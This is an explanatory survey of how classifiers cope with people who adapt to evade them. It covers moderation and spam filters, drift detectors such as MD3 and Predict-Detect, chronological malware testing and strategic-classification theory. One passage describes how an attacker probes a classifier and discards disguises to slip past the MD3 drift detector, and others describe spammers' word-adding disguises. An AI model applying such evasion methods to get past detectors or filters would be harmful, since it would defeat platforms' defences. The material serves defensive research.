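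The outside source describes rumours about moderation fairly well. It describes evaders less well, because a spammer who tries five spellings in an afternoon is responding to the filter, but faster than the developer can update it.

As a rough example of how much speed matters, suppose evaders need 2 days to find a wording that the filter misses, and the platform needs 14 days to collect examples of it, label them, retrain and deploy. The filter then recognises the current wording for 2 days out of every 16, or an eighth of the time. Cutting the platform's 14 days to 2 would raise that to half. If each update still took 14 days, the share would stay at an eighth however many times the platform retrained, as long as evaders kept finding new wordings.

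Little is known about how closely real evaders match any of these models. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how real data changed under a range of deployed models, and most experiments add an invented response to a fixed set of real records. A developer can calculate s and c from the loss function but has to estimate ε by observing how people respond.

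## How can a learner notice that it is being evaded?

To retrain a filter, a developer needs labelled examples of the messages that got past it. But when a disguised message gets through, the filter records it the same way as an ordinary one, so the system registers no error.

In this invented example, a platform receives 10,000 posts a day, 500 of which break a rule. Moderators check every post the filter flags. Then half of the rule-breakers the filter used to catch find a spelling it misses.

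| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged | 420 | 220 |
| Flagged posts that break the rule | 400 | 200 |
| Precision | 95% | 91% |
| Violations missed | 100 | 300 |
| Recall | 80% | 40% |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the filter flags. The moderators' checks give the company the first three rows but not the last two. The company sees that nine in ten flagged posts still break the rule and that the filter flags half as many posts as before, which it could easily mistake for a fall in rule-breaking.

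Statisticians call these selective labels, because a post gets a label only if the filter has selected it. Retraining on them can make the filter worse. If the company treats every unflagged post as innocent, each day's new training data contain 300 violations labelled "innocent". Of these, 200 use the new spelling, so the filter learns that the spelling is a sign of innocence.

Labels are also scarce and slow to arrive. *DRMD* (2025), a paper on detecting malicious Android apps, cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store and that an average company can review 80 by hand. Antivirus programs label many more, but their verdicts keep changing for about a year.

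### Why ordinary drift detectors miss an attack

A developer who can't label everything can still watch the unlabelled data for changes. The simplest detectors compare the features of new examples with those of the training data. They react to any change, even a harmless one such as Christmas vocabulary that a filter already classifies correctly, and every false alarm uses up labels.

Sethi and Kantardzic developed a more selective detector, MD3, which tracks how many new examples fall in the classifier's margin, the region where the classifier is unsure. It suits harmless drift that changes a few informative features but not the others, so that each example contains conflicting evidence.

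*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* describes how an attacker can avoid the MD3 detector. The attacker sends test messages, notes which ones the classifier accepts, and trains a set of models on the results, each using a random half of the features. The attacker then discards every disguise on which these models disagree. The classifier scores the remaining disguises as clearly innocent, so few fall in its margin. In a simulated attack on a classifier of phishing websites, MD3 raised no alarm. Average accuracy was about 69%, the same as with no updates, compared with 94% when the developer had every label immediately.

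### Keeping some features out of sight

Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* that a classifier that uses every informative feature makes attacks harder to detect. Suppose messages have two yes-or-no features, and ordinary messages have both while malicious ones have neither. If the classifier requires both, an attack must have both to succeed, and no later model could use these features to tell it from an ordinary message. If the classifier checks only the first feature, attacks are easier, but the attacker can't discover that the second feature matters, because changing it never changes the classifier's output. A defender who checks both features can then easily spot an attack that has the first but lacks the second.

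The trade-off is steeper with ten such features. A classifier that requires all ten lets through about 1 in 1,000 random messages, but all of those are identical to ordinary messages. A classifier that checks only one feature lets through half of all random messages, but only 1 in 512 of those matches an ordinary message.

Sethi and colleagues tested the idea by removing half of the features from several classifiers. On the phishing data, this lowered accuracy before any attack from 93.1% to 89.4%. Simulated attacks succeeded 99% of the time with or without the removal, but the removal made them more visible. Models trained on different features disagreed on 56% of the successful attacks when the classifier used half of the features, compared with 19% when it used all of them.

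A separate model trained only on the hidden features still missed 47% of the phishing attacks and 65% of the attacks on a classifier that tells people from bots by their mouse movements. Hidden features can therefore reveal that an attack is under way without identifying every message in it.

### From disagreement to a request for labels

Sethi and Kantardzic turned this into a procedure called Predict-Detect.

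1. Rank the features by how well each one separates the two classes, and deal them alternately into two sets.
2. Train a prediction model on one set and a detection model on the other. Only the prediction model's decisions take effect, so attackers can't probe the detection model.
3. Use the training data to estimate how often the two models normally disagree, how accurate the prediction model normally is, and how much both figures vary.
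4. For each new example, record 1 if the models disagree and 0 if they agree, and update a running average: new average = (1 − 1/N) × old average + (1/N) × latest record.
5. If the average moves more than three standard deviations from normal, suspect an attack and ask people to label the next N examples.
6. If accuracy on those examples is also more than three standard deviations below normal, retrain both models and return to step 3. Otherwise, treat it as a false alarm and carry on.

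Suppose N is 500 and the models normally disagree on 5% of examples, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The alarm threshold is then 8%. If an attack raises disagreement to 50%, the running average should cross the threshold after about 35 examples.

The researchers tested the procedure on four datasets: artificial data, the mouse movements, the phishing websites, and handwritten zeros and eights. They turned each into a stream in which half the examples were malicious and a simulated attacker probed the current model before attacking it. There were five rounds of 20,000 examples, and the attacker started again after each update. The table gives average accuracy.

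| Dataset | Never updated | MD3 | Predict-Detect | All labels available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 55% | 55% | 88% | 95% |
| Mouse movements | 55% | 55% | 96% | 98% |
| Phishing | 51% | 62% | 93% | 96% |
| Handwritten digits | 53% | 73% | 91% | 95% |

Predict-Detect needed labels for only 5-7% of the examples and raised at most two false alarms per dataset. Redistributing the features after each attack improved its accuracy by one or two points on average, but this also moves hidden features into the model that attackers can probe.

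These results come from a favourable setting. The innocent examples never changed during the simulation, so it can't be used to estimate how often a holiday or a news event would set off the alarm. The simulated attacker also built disguises by experimenting with feature values. A spammer who copies a real newsletter and changes only the link would copy the hidden features too, without needing to know that they matter.

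The method also needs features that carry overlapping information. With 499 features of spam emails, the weaker of two models that each used half of them was 0.3 percentage points less accurate than a model that used them all, but for phishing the loss was about four points. A platform might base its decisions on the wording of a post and use the account's behaviour only to detect evasion. It could not punish anyone for that behaviour, because evaders would notice and adapt. Secrecy also has drawbacks for honest users.

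### Testing in order of time

A developer would also want to know before launch how quickly a classifier will decay. The usual test, cross-validation, cannot show this. It shuffles the examples, divides them into, say, ten parts, and tests the classifier on each part after training it on the other nine, so the classifier can learn from a malicious app released in 2016 and be tested on a close relative from 2014.

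Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this inflates the scores of two Android malware classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid. They used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. The scores are F1 scores, a kind of average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high.

| Test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| All years shuffled together | 0.91 | 0.83 |
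| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The middle row is misleading because Android itself changes. If the harmless apps are newer than the malicious ones, a classifier can score well by recognising new system functions, which indicate an app's age rather than whether it is malicious.

The share of malware in the test also affects the score. When the researchers trained MaMaDroid on 90% malware and tested it in the correct order, it scored 0.30 on a test with 10% malware and 0.96 on a test with 90%. The second test had few harmless apps for it to flag wrongly.

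Pendlebury and colleagues therefore set three rules. All training examples must be older than all test examples, malicious and harmless examples must come from the same period, and the test must contain a realistic share of malicious ones. They also propose a summary score called area under time. For a measure f taken in each of N months,

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ (f(month k) + f(month k + 1))/2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1,

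which is roughly the average of the monthly scores. MaMaDroid's average precision over the two years was 0.77 and its average recall 0.20, so a company that checked only the flagged apps would have had little idea how much it was missing.

Testing in date order still doesn't measure how people respond to the classifier under test. People writing malware in 2015 were trying to get past that year's security software, and few if any had encountered MaMaDroid, which researchers published later. Harmless apps also changed over those years. The fall from 0.83 to 0.32 therefore reflects both ordinary drift and evasion of other systems, and a classifier that attackers could probe might decay faster.

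### Quarantining unfamiliar examples

Another approach is to let the classifier withhold a prediction. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) compared new apps statistically with the training data to detect an ageing classifier before its accuracy dropped. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) refined the method and tested it more strictly.

The method first needs a measure of how strange an example is for a given class, such as its distance from the class's average. When the classifier labels a new app "harmless", the method calculates

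p = share of known harmless apps that are at least as strange as the new one.

If 20 of 1,000 known harmless apps are at least as strange as a new app, the new app's p-value is 0.02. If the threshold for harmless apps is 0.05, the new app is quarantined for a person to examine. A classifier's own confidence can't replace this test, because it can be very high for an example that resembles nothing in the training data.

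Barbero and colleagues trained Drebin on one year of apps and tested it on the next four. When no apps were quarantined, it became worse than random guessing in less than a year. Two versions of their quarantine method kept F1 above 0.8 for two years on the apps they did not quarantine. They quarantined about 26 apps a day on average, within the estimated capacity of 80 a day, though the number rose each year. Quarantining by the classifier's own probabilities helped very little.

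In both versions, F1 on the quarantined apps was zero, which means the classifier would have misclassified all the malicious ones. Barbero and colleagues conclude that it would have misclassified the harmless ones too, but F1 doesn't count harmless apps that a classifier correctly passes, so a score of zero can't show this.

They also found that the original test of Transcend made the task too easy. It simulated drift by joining two separate collections of apps, so the training and test malware differed far more than they would if the malware had evolved naturally.

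Quarantine works best against material unlike what the classifier has seen before. It misses disguises that closely copy innocent examples, and it will often hold up harmless people who write unusually. On a platform where sex educators and teenagers alter their spelling to be safe, many of the quarantined posts might be theirs.

### What recent malware studies add

Retrained classifiers still need monitoring, because experiments in the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) show that they may perform inconsistently over time. *LAMDA* (2025) gives researchers better data for studying this, with more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. *CITADEL* (2025), which uses *LAMDA* among other datasets, assumes that nobody can keep labelling apps at Android's scale. It adapts a classifier using labels for a small number of chosen apps, plus many unlabelled apps.

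*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a developer could retrain only when a detector reports drift. The paper's new detector learns the region where most past examples lie and tracks the ratio of examples outside it to examples inside. Across 20 pairings of malware families and four kinds of classifier, retraining after an alarm was almost as accurate as retraining on every batch and required fewer retrainings.

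The researchers trained each new model on part of a batch and tested it on the rest of the same batch, which assumes that labels arrive immediately. They also tuned the classifiers on the test data, because they had too few examples to set some aside, and they describe the results as an upper bound. The classifiers distinguished one malware family from another, not malicious apps from harmless ones.

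*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) examines whether confidence scores and quarantine stay dependable as apps change, but it explicitly assumes natural drift. Studies that replay old data in chronological order can't include an attacker who reacts to the classifier being tested.

### Where fresh labels come from

Every method so far eventually needs a person to label examples, and a classifier can't reliably do this itself. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, a malware detector that updates itself using its own predictions as labels. It handled drift for most of two years, but its performance deteriorated in the last four months as it trained on its own wrong labels.

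| Source of labels | What it is good for | Does it estimate how much the filter misses? |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Measuring | Yes, if reviewers can recognise violations |
| User reports | Finding content that upsets its readers | No |
| Expert review | Settling difficult cases | Only if the cases come from a random sample |
| Red-team exercise | Finding disguises before others use them | No |

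In a random audit, reviewers label a random sample that includes posts the filter did not flag. In the opening example, 300 of the 9,780 unflagged posts break the rule after the change. An audit of 1,000 unflagged posts would find about 31 violations, and sampling error would put the platform's estimate of recall between roughly 33% and 51%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that recall is no longer 80%. If only 5 posts in 10,000 broke the rule, the same audit would probably find no violations.

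When violations are rare, reviewers can check more examples from the places where violations are likely. Sethi and Kantardzic tried this on artificial data in which 5% of examples were malicious, with a limit of 25 labels for every 500 examples. With random selection, 4% of the labeled examples were malicious, or about one in 25. Taking up to half of the labeled examples from those on which the two models disagreed raised this share to 48%, and F1 over the whole stream rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

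Such a sample is better for retraining, but an unweighted count would make it look as if half of all traffic is malicious. Weighting each example by the number it represents corrects this. If reviewers check 200 of the 400 posts on which the models disagree, and 200 of the 9,380 other unflagged posts, a violation in the first group counts as 2 and one in the second as about 47. The estimate is unbiased as long as every post has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

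A common method is to label the examples about which the classifier is least certain, and this is efficient when nobody is attacking it. Pendlebury and colleagues found that labelling 1% of the new apps this way, 709 in two years, raised Drebin's average F1 from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling all 71,988 raised it to 0.82. But the method would find few disguises from an attacker who discards those that leave the classifier uncertain.

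User reports are fast and cost the platform little, but whether a post gets reported depends on who reads it. Strangers who receive pill advertisements may report them. Members of a community that promotes eating disorders have little reason to report each other, so reports could fall to zero while the community grows. Groups can also falsely report people they dislike.

Experts reduce errors in the labels, including those used in audits. A reviewer who doesn't know a code will mark a coded violation as harmless, and the audit will then overestimate recall. But an expert who sees only flagged or quarantined posts learns nothing about the rest.

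In a red-team exercise, a developer asks people to try to evade the filter. If they succeed in 60 of 100 attempts, the filter has weaknesses, but the share of real violations it misses may differ from 60% because it depends on how many real users know the same tricks.

### A test protocol

A test for a classifier whose target adapts can combine these methods, starting by splitting the data by date according to the three rules of Pendlebury and colleagues. The developer should also use only the labels that were available at each date, so that a label that took a year to settle isn't used in training a day after the example appeared. If the classifier is built on a language model, that model's training text must also predate the test data.

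The next step is to test the filter against an opponent who responds to its current version. The opponent sees what a real user would see, such as a row of hash signs or just a fall in views, and has a fixed number of attempts. A disguise succeeds only if it passes the filter and still serves its purpose. For language, this means that the intended readers understand it, which people from the relevant community can judge best.

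The test then runs for several rounds. In each round, the opponent attacks the current classifier, then the developer collects labels within a realistic budget and retrains it. The opponent should be able to reuse old disguises, since people remember them. The developer should also run the same rounds without the opponent. The difference between the two runs shows how much of the decay in performance comes from evasion and how much from ordinary drift.

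Every round should include innocent users, with separate results for those who write about sensitive subjects, use a dialect or alter words out of caution. The average false positive rate can be low even when the rate for a small group is high.

The main result is the time until recall drops to half its launch value while the developer holds the false positive rate fixed. Average recall can hide such a drop. A classifier that catches 60% of violations every month for a year has the same average as one that catches 90% for six months and 30% for the next six, but the second classifier's recall has more than halved by the seventh month.

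A simulated opponent may make a thousand attempts in an hour, so the developer should report the halving time in attempts as well as days, and state what the opponent could see. A weak simulated opponent will make any classifier appear to last longer than it would in use.

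## Can a classifier be trained for the response it will provoke?

A test against a simulated opponent shows how soon a filter will fail. A developer who can predict the opponent's disguises could also train the filter on them before anyone uses them. To do this, the developer needs a model of what people want and how hard each change is for them to make, and the filter will be only as good as that model.

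### The cheapest disguise

Dalvi and colleagues tried training a naive Bayes spam filter for the response it would provoke. In their game, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses points for every change to a message. The filter's owner gains 1 point for each correct decision and loses 1 for each missed spam message. The owner also loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking an ordinary message, depending on the version of the game. When that penalty is 10, the owner should block a message only if the odds that it is spam are better than 5.5 to 1.

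The spammer looks for the changes that lose the fewest points while bringing the total weight of a message's words below the filter's threshold, and makes them if they lose less than 20 points. Suppose the spammer loses 1 point for each added word, and a message is 5 units over the threshold. Adding "linguistics" lowers the total by 4 units and "meeting" lowers it by 3, so the spammer adds both words and gets the message through for a loss of 2 points.

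The filter's owner can do the same calculation in reverse. For each message x′ that arrives, the owner works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up how common they were:

P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would send as x′.

In an invented example, the owner's training data contain 6 legitimate messages and 2 spam messages with a certain combination of words. An ordinary filter lets such messages through. But if the spammer would rewrite another 40 spam messages to contain this combination, the odds that a message with it is spam become 42 to 6, or 7 to 1, and the owner should block such messages.

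### Results on a linguistics mailing list

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 ordinary messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words, add words totalling up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from a dictionary. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter missed at a false-positive penalty of 10.

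| What the spammer did | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not reported |
| Added words, paying per word | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, paying per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words defeated the ordinary filter completely, but the aware filter caught about as many altered messages as the ordinary filter had caught unaltered ones. The aware filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages. It blocked none in the two word-adding versions and one in the synonym version, while the ordinary filter blocked one or two.

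This success depends heavily on the assumptions that each side knows what the other stands to lose and gain, that the training data contain no disguised messages, and that innocent senders never change their wording. It also depends on the spammer expecting to face the ordinary filter and always choosing the easiest disguise that would get past it.

A spammer could evade the aware filter by adding more words than necessary. In the example above, removing either added word would put the message back over the threshold. If the spammer also added "grammar", worth another 3 units, the message would pass the ordinary filter even with one of the three words removed. It would then no longer be the minimal disguise of any message, so the aware filter would treat it as the ordinary filter does and let it through.

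A spammer who did nothing could also escape. The aware filter's formula gives a probability of zero to undisguised spam that could have been disguised with little effort, because a rational spammer would have disguised it. The filter therefore treats a message that looks like obvious spam as legitimate, which is why it blocked fewer ordinary messages. A developer could run both filters and block whatever either one flags, which would stop spammers who don't disguise their messages but not those who add an extra word.

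Dalvi and colleagues also ran repeated rounds of the version where each added word reduces the spammer's payoff. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and disguised messages to get past that model, and the filter's owner then adapted. Although the filter anticipated the spammer's next move, the game never reached an equilibrium, and the owner's average payoff alternated between two values. The spammer added the most innocent-looking words, which made them common in spam. They then stopped looking innocent, so the spammer dropped them, and once they were rare in spam they looked innocent again. The adversary-aware filter still beat the ordinary one in every round.

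### Choosing a rule that people will see

A spammer who expects the ordinary filter will sooner or later notice that it has changed. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, avoided relying on the opponent's ignorance by changing the order of moves. A player called Jury publishes a classifier f, which accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each person. A player called Contestant sees f and may change a person's features from x to y at a cost c(x, y), which both players know. Contestant chooses y to maximise

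f(y) − c(x, y).

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 to Contestant, so Contestant makes a change only if it leads to acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury wants to accept the people who deserved it on their original features. The commitment rule is Jury's best choice given how Contestant will respond.

Their opening example is a school that uses the number of books in a family's home to predict how well a child will do, although parents can buy books nobody reads. As an invented illustration, suppose children from homes with at least 100 books do well and the others don't. Suppose also that each extra book costs 0.05 and a family will buy up to 39 to get a child admitted. If the school sets the cut-off at 100, every family with 61 or more gets in. If it sets the cut-off at 139, only families that started with at least 100 will buy enough to reach it, so the school makes no mistakes.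 But a deserving family with 100 books has to buy 39 more that it has no use for.

Hardt and colleagues show that a version of this works whenever each state has a score and the cost of a change is the difference between two scores. People will move to the lowest-scoring acceptable state, whatever Jury accepts, so only that score affects who gets in. Jury can therefore rank all states by score and use labelled examples to choose a cut-off. This is fast even when the original concept is hard to learn.

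They tested the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places, half of them spam. They assigned a penalty to each change based on what a spammer would lose by making it. Removing a web address or phone number carried a high penalty because the spam might no longer serve its purpose, while adding words carried a low one. The simulated spammers faced different penalties from the ones the researchers gave the algorithm, but the method still beat a standard linear classifier, even when spammers changed their reviews only a little.

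With costs of this kind, each feature's weight comes entirely from its cost, and the labelled examples only set the cut-off. A feature that was hard to change but unrelated to spam would still get a large weight. Hardt and colleagues limited this problem by starting with the 15 features that best separated spam from other reviews. They also mixed in the standard classifier's weights, and the hybrid was more accurate over a wide range of settings.

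### When the best rule is hard to find

Language doesn't fit a model that assigns each state a single level of difficulty, because how hard a wording is to reach depends on the starting point. A harmless joke and a threat may each be one word away from the same sentence but far from each other. If the developer accepts that sentence, anyone who can easily reach it will be accepted. To accept harmless users and keep out harmful ones, the developer has to choose a whole set of wordings to accept, and the benefit of accepting each one depends on which others are accepted.

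Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard when costs can take any form, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. This is true even if the developer knows everyone's correct label. Anagnostides and colleagues strengthen the result by showing that, under a similar assumption from complexity theory, no efficient method can always find even a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve. Both results concern the worst case, and a developer may be satisfied with a rule that is better than the current one.

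Later researchers have relaxed many of the original assumptions. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of this work, describes a result about developers who don't know the manipulation cost. If they train for one assumed cost, they have no useful guarantee unless it is exactly right, so the researchers who proved this minimise the worst error over a range of possible costs. The Apontador experiment suggests that a wrong guess can still work well in practice, but the researchers chose which wrong guesses to test.

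Other work replaces costs with a graph that connects each example to the disguises within its reach. This is closer to how people change words. Podimata reports an algorithm that learns from one example at a time and makes a number of mistakes at most proportional to

Δ × ln(number of candidate rules),

where Δ is the largest number of disguises available to any example. With a million candidate rules, the logarithm is about 14. The formula then gives about 140 for 10 disguises and 140,000 for 10,000, so the guarantee means little for a language in which almost any word can become a code.

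Ordinary guarantees for online learning compare a learner's performance with that of the best fixed rule on the data that actually arrived. Podimata's survey describes an alternative, Stackelberg regret, which compares the learner's performance with how the best fixed rule would have done once people had responded to it. In some settings, every method that does well by one standard does badly by the other.

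### Relying less on data that people can change

The school could undo the gaming completely because every family found books equally easy to buy. It couldn't do this if some families could get books more cheaply than others, because 139 books might belong to a studious family or to one with an uncle in the book trade. Frankel and Kartik (2019) study this situation in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. Their model has the same form as the marketplace that predicts sellers' reliability from review scores, where some sellers are better than others at getting fake reviews.

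Their main result is that a decision maker should commit to relying less on manipulable data than a rule refitted to current data would. Any rule's error has two parts. Information loss is the error that would remain even if the marketplace made the best use of the scores it now sees, because fake reviews make them less informative. Misallocation loss is the extra error from not making the best use of those scores. The table shows both for the marketplace when v, the variance in sellers' ability to manipulate, is 1.

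| Rule | Weight on reviews | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore reviews | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Commitment rule | 0.590 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| Stable rule | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Naive rule | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The stable rule makes the best possible use of the scores it brings about, so its misallocation loss is zero. Near that minimum, a small change in the weight adds very little misallocation loss. But a small reduction also gives sellers less reason to buy reviews, which lowers information loss by more. If the marketplace lowers the weight by 0.01 from its stable value, information loss falls by about 0.0064 and misallocation loss rises by about 0.0004. Further reductions help until the weight reaches 0.590.

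In this example, commitment reduces the error by only 9%. When v is 10, a value at which ordinary retraining cycles, the commitment rule uses a weight of 0.32. Its error is 0.57, compared with 0.61 for the stable rule. The benefit can be much larger if the least reliable sellers are also the best at manipulating reviews. Frankel and Kartik describe an extreme case in which the stable rule is hardly better than ignoring the data and the commitment rule is almost perfect.

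The commitment rule is hard to keep because refitting to the marketplace's own data will always appear to improve on it. At a weight of 0.590, sellers buy fewer reviews, so the scores look trustworthy and a refit would raise the weight to 0.742. That would lower the error on current data from 0.289 to 0.258, but once sellers responded, the error would rise to 0.370, worse than under the stable rule. A team that retrains automatically and deploys whatever does best on recent data will therefore undo the commitment without noticing.

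Competition can also prevent commitment. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that uses credit data less than its competitors do is at a disadvantage, even if all the banks would predict better by using the data less. A dominant search engine or social media platform has more freedom to commit, because people adapt mainly to its own rule.

In some cases the advice reverses, and the decision maker may want a heavier weight than the stable rule's. This can happen when skill at manipulation is itself useful, as when the ability to prepare for a test predicts success at university, or when the decision maker wants people to put in more effort. Neither exception seems likely for spam, where skill at evading the filter is no reason to let a message through. A platform that also cares about the effort harmless users waste on getting past its rules has a further reason to lower the weight.

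### Manipulation costs as a penalty

A penalty for large weights can stop retraining from cycling, and it also makes a model rely less on its features. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) connects this kind of penalty to manipulation costs.

In their model, a statistician has clean data from the past and publishes a formula that adds up people's features, each multiplied by a weight. People then inflate their features to get a higher prediction. If shifting a feature by a costs (c/2)a², the best shift for a feature with weight β is β/c, which raises the prediction by β²/c. Over all features, the statistician's predictions are therefore too high by

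(sum of squared weights) / c.

For example, if the weights are 0.6 and 0.8 and c = 2, people shift the features by 0.3 and 0.4, which makes every prediction 0.5 too high.

Ridge regression, one of the most common penalised methods, keeps the sum of squared weights small. Lasso, the other common method, limits the sum of the weights' absolute values. It corresponds to a case where shifting a feature by less than one unit takes almost no effort, but shifting it further takes too much to be worthwhile. Everyone then shifts every feature by one unit, and the error is the sum of the absolute weights. A developer who uses either penalty for its usual purpose also gets some protection against manipulation.

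The match assumes that all features are equally hard to change. If they aren't, the penalty should divide each feature's squared weight by a measure of how hard that feature is to change. An equal penalty is therefore too small for the features that are easiest to fake.

Hennessy and Goodhart find that standard penalties are unsuitable when the cost depends on the percentage by which someone inflates a feature. Overstating income by 10% may be equally easy for a large company and a small one, but the large company adds far more to its figure. The error therefore differs from person to person, and neither penalty measures it. Suppose past data give a weight of 0.75, and c is 1. If the statistician publishes that weight, people inflate the feature by 75% and the prediction is far too high. If the statistician publishes 0.5 instead, people inflate the feature by 50%, and 0.5 × 1.5 gives the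 intended 0.75.

When everyone shifts by the same absolute amount, the correction is even simpler, because the statistician can leave the weights alone and subtract the total error from every prediction. Both corrections come from the same general procedure. For each candidate set of weights, the statistician calculates how people would change the training data in response, measures the error on the changed data, and picks the candidate with the lowest error. Ordinary cross-validation can't replace this procedure. The held-out examples are as clean as the training examples, so cross-validation fails to detect the bias, as Hennessy and Goodhart note.

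The corrected predictions are as accurate as if nobody had manipulated anything, but people still spend resources on manipulation because anyone who stopped would get a lower prediction. A regulator who counted this waste would choose a larger penalty than a statistician who cares only about accuracy.

This correction is exact only if everyone faces the same known costs. If people differ in ways the statistician can't observe, the marketplace's problem returns and no adjustment can recover all the lost information.

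### What if people don't respond perfectly?

Most of these models assume that people know the rule and respond to it optimally. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) argues that this assumption is a poor basis for designing classifiers that accept or reject people.

Their first objection is that the assumption predicts patterns that real data often lack. If every family in the school example responded perfectly to a cut-off of 139, many would own exactly 139 books and none would own between 100 and 138. No family would buy a few too many or stop just short. More generally, if people respond perfectly to a cut-off and any of them change, the data must have a jump at the cut-off and an empty region below it. That region stays empty even if changing is harder for some people than for others.

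Jagadeesan and colleagues give three cases without such jumps. American credit scores from 2003 were spread smoothly around 620, a common cut-off for the best loans. Restaurant ratings on Yelp showed no significant jump at the points where the site rounds them up to the next half star, though restaurants can gain from fake reviews. Scores on New York's high school exit exams jumped at the pass mark while teachers could adjust their own students' marks, but the jumps disappeared after grading reforms. In a field experiment in Kenya, too, people who knew the exact rule responded very unevenly.

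The credit and restaurant cases are weaker evidence than they look. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that lenders use different cut-offs and other information, and a smooth distribution could also mean that few people tried to manipulate their scores. The exams are more informative because they show both kinds of behaviour. Teachers hit the pass mark precisely because they knew it and controlled the score, whereas students knew it but couldn't control their scores so exactly. A spammer who can test messages against a filter before sending them is like the teachers, but a video creator who guesses at a platform's rules knows even less than the students did.

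The second objection is that rules that assume perfect responses are brittle. When every family responds perfectly, the cut-off of 139 is stable, because nobody owns between 100 and 138 books and so the school has no reason to lower it. But if 1% of families never respond, some of them will own between 100 and 138 books. Their children would do well, so the school would make fewer mistakes on current data by lowering the cut-off to 100. Once it does, families with 61 books start buying more, and the school has to raise the cut-off again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that in one-feature models like this, no stable rule exists if even a tiny random share of people never responds and the rest respond perfectly. Retraining then alternates between a low and a high cut-off.

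"Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification" also shows that assuming people respond perfectly to a classifier leads to the harshest rule. The paper compares a broad class of models in which nobody spends more on being accepted than acceptance is worth to them. Of these, the model with perfect responses leads the decision maker to choose the highest cut-off, and so creates the highest social burden, which is the average effort or money that deserving people must spend to be accepted. If people are in fact less strategic, the decision maker imposes the extra burden and also gets a less accurate rule.

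### Responding to a blurred rule

Their alternative, the noisy response model, assumes that each person responds optimally to a slightly wrong version of the rule. If the true parameters are θ, a person responds to θ plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the school's cut-off is 139, a family with 110 books might think it is 130, buy 20 and be rejected. Another with 110 might think it is 145, buy 35 and get in with six to spare. A third might think it is 155 and buy none.

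Because the errors vary, the jump and the gap disappear, and a small change in the rule causes only a small change in the data. A rule that is at least locally stable then exists, even if some people never respond. In simulations with 100,000 people, the best cut-off and the social burden both fell as σ rose. As σ approaches zero, the model becomes the one with perfect responses, so a developer can use it for both skilled and unskilled evaders.

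The developer also has only a few quantities to estimate. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest asking a random sample of people what they think the rule is, which gives an estimate of σ, and measuring manipulation costs in separate experiments. The developer could then calculate a good rule without first trying bad ones on the public.

The model treats people's errors as independent and centred on the truth, which is its weak point for moderation. If a rumour moves everyone's guess in the same direction, as probably happened with the film-recap creators who disguised the word "first", the errors don't average out. A survey of people's beliefs would still be useful, but as well as σ, the developer would need to estimate the average error and how far people copy each other.

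## How much accuracy is lost when the rule is made public?

A developer who expects people to see a rule needs to know how hard each feature is to change, and most of the theory assumes this is already known. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured it in a field experiment in Kenya. They used the measurements to design rules, showed the rules to people who could earn money by gaming them, and recorded how much accuracy the rules lost. The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2026.

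### An app that paid people for how they used their phones

The researchers modelled the experiment on digital credit, in which an app decides whether to offer a small loan based on how the applicant uses their phone. Financial regulations prevented them from lending to participants, so their app made payments instead. They recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi, and the app recorded more than 1,000 features of each person's phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level. Each week it offered a new "challenge", worth up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) for most of the study.

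In control weeks, everyone who uploaded their data received the same amount, which showed how people behaved when they had nothing to gain by changing. In other weeks, the app paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random for each person, and some rates were deductions.

In the last phase, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted that they were, say, high earners or intelligent. The payment rose steadily with the prediction, with no cut-off. Some participants were told only which trait the app was predicting and how much they could earn. Others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how much they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts.

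### What it costs to change a behaviour

The researchers assumed the same kind of cost as Hennessy and Goodhart, (c/2)a² for changing a behaviour by an amount a, so a higher c means that the behaviour is harder to change. People's best response is then

observed behaviour = natural behaviour + weight / c,

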